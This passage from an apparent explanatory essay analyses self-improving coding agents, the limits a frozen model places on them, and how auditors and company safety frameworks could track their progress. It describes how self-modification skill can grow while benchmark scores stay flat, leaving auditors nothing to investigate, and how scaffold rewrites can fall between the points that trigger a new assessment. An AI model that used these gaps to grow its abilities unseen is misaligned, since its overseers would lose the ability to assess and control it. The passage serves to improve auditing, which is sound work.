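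| Generation | $c$ = 0.1, $m$ = 2.5, $K$ = 33 | $c$ = 0, $m$ = 3, $K$ = 40 | $c$ = −0.075, $m$ = 3, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 22.6 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| 15 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| 20 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

The modifiers in the left-hand run become more than twice as skilled, those in the middle run never change, and those in the right-hand run lose four-fifths of their skill. Yet the middle and right-hand curves are identical, because $3-0.075x$ equals $3(1-x/40)$, and the left-hand curve is never more than 1.2 points from them. No benchmark in the experiments so far could detect a 1.2-point difference in a single run.

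The three runs can be told apart by having the twentieth agent in each make one edit to a copy of their shared first agent. The copy still has all its room for improvement, so the gain depends only on the twentieth agent's skill at modifying agents. The gain is 5.6 points in the left-hand run, 3.0 in the middle run and 0.6 in the right-hand run.

The DGM's comparison with a fixed modifier is the closest anyone has come to measuring $c$ for coding agents. The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench, and the version with a fixed modifier gained 19. If the six changes in the best agent count as six generations and the ceiling had no effect, the ratio of these gains gives a $c$ of about 0.18. But a single new tool that made every edit after the first 70% more productive would produce the same ratio without any compounding.

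### Three ways for the skills to come apart

In the mildest case, benchmark scores rise while the agents remain only as good at modifying agents as the first one was. The search collects edits that help with benchmark tasks, such as instructions for running Django's tests. The score rises steadily while useful edits are easy to find, then levels off. The DGM's Polyglot run may have been partly like this, since its best scaffold barely changed the measured coding performance of the model that made the edits.

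In this case, a straight-line forecast works until the score nears the ceiling, while a forecast that assumes compounding is far too high. A developer who watches only the score will think the agents are getting better at self-improvement. This mistake costs money, because the first agent could have made all the edits, but it isn't dangerous. An auditor who makes the same mistake will raise the alarm too early.

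If the score rises while self-modification skill falls, the loop stalls. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, SICA nearly stalled when its highest-scoring agent could not complete another edit. A gradual decline is harder to recognize. In the growth model with $m$ at 1 and $c$ at −0.1, the generation 20 agent's next edit adds only 0.12 points, although the first agent could still add a full point.

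A plateau caused by lost self-modification skill looks the same on a score curve as one caused by the language model's limit. A developer who thinks the model is the cause will pay for a better one, when letting an earlier agent edit the latest agent's code might be enough. An archive like the DGM's doesn't provide this fix automatically, because when the DGM returns to an earlier agent, that agent edits its own code and the new branch starts without the later gains.

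The reverse case, in which self-modification skill rises while the score stays flat, matters most for safety. Wang and colleagues describe a strategy like this, in which agents improve themselves first and raise their scores later. Suppose a line of agents spends ten generations only on getting better at editing agents, and each generation makes later edits 10% more productive. An edit that was worth 1 point is then worth 2.6, but the score hasn't moved. If the agents now turn to coding, by generation 17 they overtake a line that gained 1 point in every generation, and by generation 20 they lead by 26 points to 20.

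A forecast based on the first ten generations would have predicted no growth, and an auditor who looked only at scores would have seen nothing to investigate. The hyperagents that Zhang and colleagues transferred to maths grading were in this position. They had the same starting score as the first hyperagent but far better modifiers.

A search that picks parents by score is unlikely to follow this path for long, because agents with flat scores get few chances to reproduce. A search that rewards agents for their descendants' growth would be more likely to follow it. The hidden skill also matters less if the language model caps what any scaffold can achieve. Late gains will then be sudden but limited, and other agents may catch up, as they nearly did with the transferred hyperagents.

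### What a frozen model guarantees

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that freezing the model guarantees a ceiling eventually, but not steady behaviour on the way there. (A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights.) Their argument begins with a quality measure $V$ that lies between 0 and 1. If $z_0$ is the starting version and round $t$ raises the expected quality by at least $\eta_t$, the gains can't add up to more than the room available at the start:

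$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t\le 1-V(z_0)$$

The gains must therefore shrink towards zero. To apply this to agents with frozen weights $W$, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues replace the 1 with $V^*(W)$, the best quality that any scaffold could reach with those weights. They make two assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes that the agent is able to make, even though the model stays the same.
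- No scaffold that the model can build will ever exceed $V^*(W)$.

Their example for the first assumption is an agent that faces a flaky test, one that sometimes fails even when the code is correct. The agent writes a script that isolates the problem and keeps it for later rounds. It can then check patches it couldn't check before, so the set of possible edits can grow even though the model is frozen.

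The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it depends less on the frozen model than the argument implies. Any score that stops at 100% must level off, whether or not someone retrains the model. Even an agent with no limit on its ability to improve itself would show shrinking gains on SWE-bench. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires a bounded measure. For open-ended measures, such as how many transactions a program handles per second, they offer only informal reasons to expect a plateau.

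They also prove that if the set of reachable edits grows enough to keep every gain above some fixed minimum, quality increases without limit. This can't happen on a scale from 0 to 1, so the proof of unlimited growth needs an unbounded measure of quality, while the proof of a ceiling needs a bounded one. The two results therefore differ as much in how they measure quality as in the kind of agent they describe.

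The second assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. An auditor needs to know how high $V^*(W)$ is, and nobody has measured it. If an agent solves 20% of the tasks and the ceiling is 95%, the theorem allows a gain of another 75 points and doesn't restrict when it happens. Fifty generations of tiny gains followed by a jump of 60 points would satisfy the inequality, so a plateau is not evidence that an agent has reached its ceiling.

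The ceiling also disappears if the scaffold can change the weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of SEAL, a system in which a model writes data for its own further training. A scaffold that could call a stronger model would avoid the ceiling in much the same way.

In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) proves a different kind of limit on self-improvement. An agent with a fixed set of outside resources can't gain the ability to answer a class of questions that no program with those resources could answer, even by rewriting the procedure that improves it. This limit applies regardless of time and memory, so an agent could become a thousand times faster at repairing software without approaching it. Lu claims no limit on practical improvement.

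### Evidence for the ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave an agent up to four rounds to solve each of 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, using two Claude models. After the first round, the best score so far rose by an average of 9.7, then 3.6, then 3.3 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 15.6, then 6.8, then 2.9 points with the stronger Claude Sonnet. But the agent stopped working on a task once it had solved it, so there were more tasks in each later round on which it could gain nothing. The agent also revised only its answers, whereas a self-improving agent revises its own scaffold.

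Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also studied 401 AI-assisted programming sessions at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the changes got smaller over the session. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions by programmers who worked before AI tools existed, where a frozen language model could not have been the cause. The researchers say their data show that revision levels off but not why.

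They propose an experiment that could show whether better scaffolds extend what a model can do. One frozen model would work with four scaffolds in turn:

1. no tools
2. the ability to run tests
3. the ability to search the code as well
4. the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds

For each scaffold, the researchers would measure coverage, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of many attempts. Coverage would rise if a scaffold let the agent solve new tasks, but not if it only made success more reliable. If coverage were the same for all four scaffolds, auditing the model alone would miss nothing on those tasks.

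Nobody has run this experiment, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured nearly the same thing on Terminal-Bench. Five rounds of scaffold evolution produced no detectable increase in coverage, though a cruder starting scaffold like the DGM's may have more room to improve.

### What an auditor could measure

AI companies already test their models with good scaffolds, but according to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the triggers for a new assessment mostly concern training. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to the end of a run of post-training, the stage that follows the main training. Anthropic's refers to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. OpenAI's also covers new agent systems that substantially advance the frontier, but lets the company judge which ones do. An agent that rewrites its scaffold between two assessments would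 not normally trigger another.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues sensibly recommend monitoring whether the scaffold is expanding what the agent can do, but the recommendation is hard to apply. They admit that no clear line separates ordinary reasoning from adding a capability, since even writing and running a new test lets an agent check patches that it couldn't check before. The rule would also cause many false alarms, because a growing set of possible edits doesn't necessarily produce growing gains. The DGM generated 80 agents in about two weeks, and a full safety assessment of each would be impractical.

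Benchmark scores are easier to track, but they stop being useful once a model solves nearly every task. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had reached that point by its February 2026 risk report, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 primarily on a survey of 16 staff members.

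A more direct check would be to measure self-modification skill at regular intervals, using the same reference agent and budget each time. This measurement distinguished the three simulated runs when their scores agreed. It would show whether skill is growing while the score stays flat, and whether a problem lies in a failing modifier or in a language model that has reached its limit. At the DGM's prices, testing 72 children of one modifier on Polyglot with o3-mini would cost about $360, plus the cost of the edits. The auditor would need several reference agents, because a modifier may be good at improving one kind of agent but poor at improving another.

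### The loop inside an AI company

AI companies run a larger version of this loop, in which models help write the code for training and testing their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Yet in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's research staff. The model also did not cross Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress attributable to AI.

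This resembles a rising coding score without a matching rise in self-improvement, but only by analogy, because a test of whether the two skills are coupled would keep the model fixed, while at Anthropic the weights, computing power, staff and projects all change together. The share of code that Claude writes measures how much work the company delegates to it, not how well it codes. People also choose most of the research directions and review the results, and Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if Claude produces code faster than people can check it. The pace of progress could therefore lag behind coding skill even if the two skills were tightly coupled in the model.

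Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when a loop of this kind would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given capability, let $\dot A$ be the rate at which it improves, and let $C$ be the capability of the models. The condition is

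$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity named first when the second rises by 1%. The first term is the effect of past progress on further progress, which is often negative because the easy ideas are found first. The product is the contribution of the AI loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which in turn find better algorithms. This contribution is zero if either elasticity in the product is zero.

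Positive coupling alone is not enough to meet this condition. In the growth model with $c$ at 0.1 and no ceiling, total skill eventually grows at a steady rate of about 10% per generation. Cunningham and colleagues treat such exponential growth as the borderline between acceleration and fizzling out.

They also separate narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones enter the condition. A benchmark of broad capabilities could therefore stay nearly flat while the loop accelerated, much as a coding score may not reflect improvement in a modifier.

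A self-improvement loop can also speed up for a while and then stop accelerating. Suppose training requires two processes that each take 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving that process's time cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, and halving it again cuts the total to 62.5, but further improvements can't bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to help much more with some parts of research than with others. The same could happen to a coding agent that became excellent at implementing changes but no better at choosing them.

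Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional index point raised research productivity by at least 15%. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from Claude. By then the index had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, so the speed-up comes to 9% per point, compounded. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

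The result is sensitive to its inputs. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering all stages of training, that efficiency improves tenfold per year. If research effort still triples, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But if the real speed-up was twofold, the gain per point would be only about 4%, which is too low under either assumption. They expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, and they ask companies to publish data that would settle the question, such as the share of research spending that goes on running AI models.
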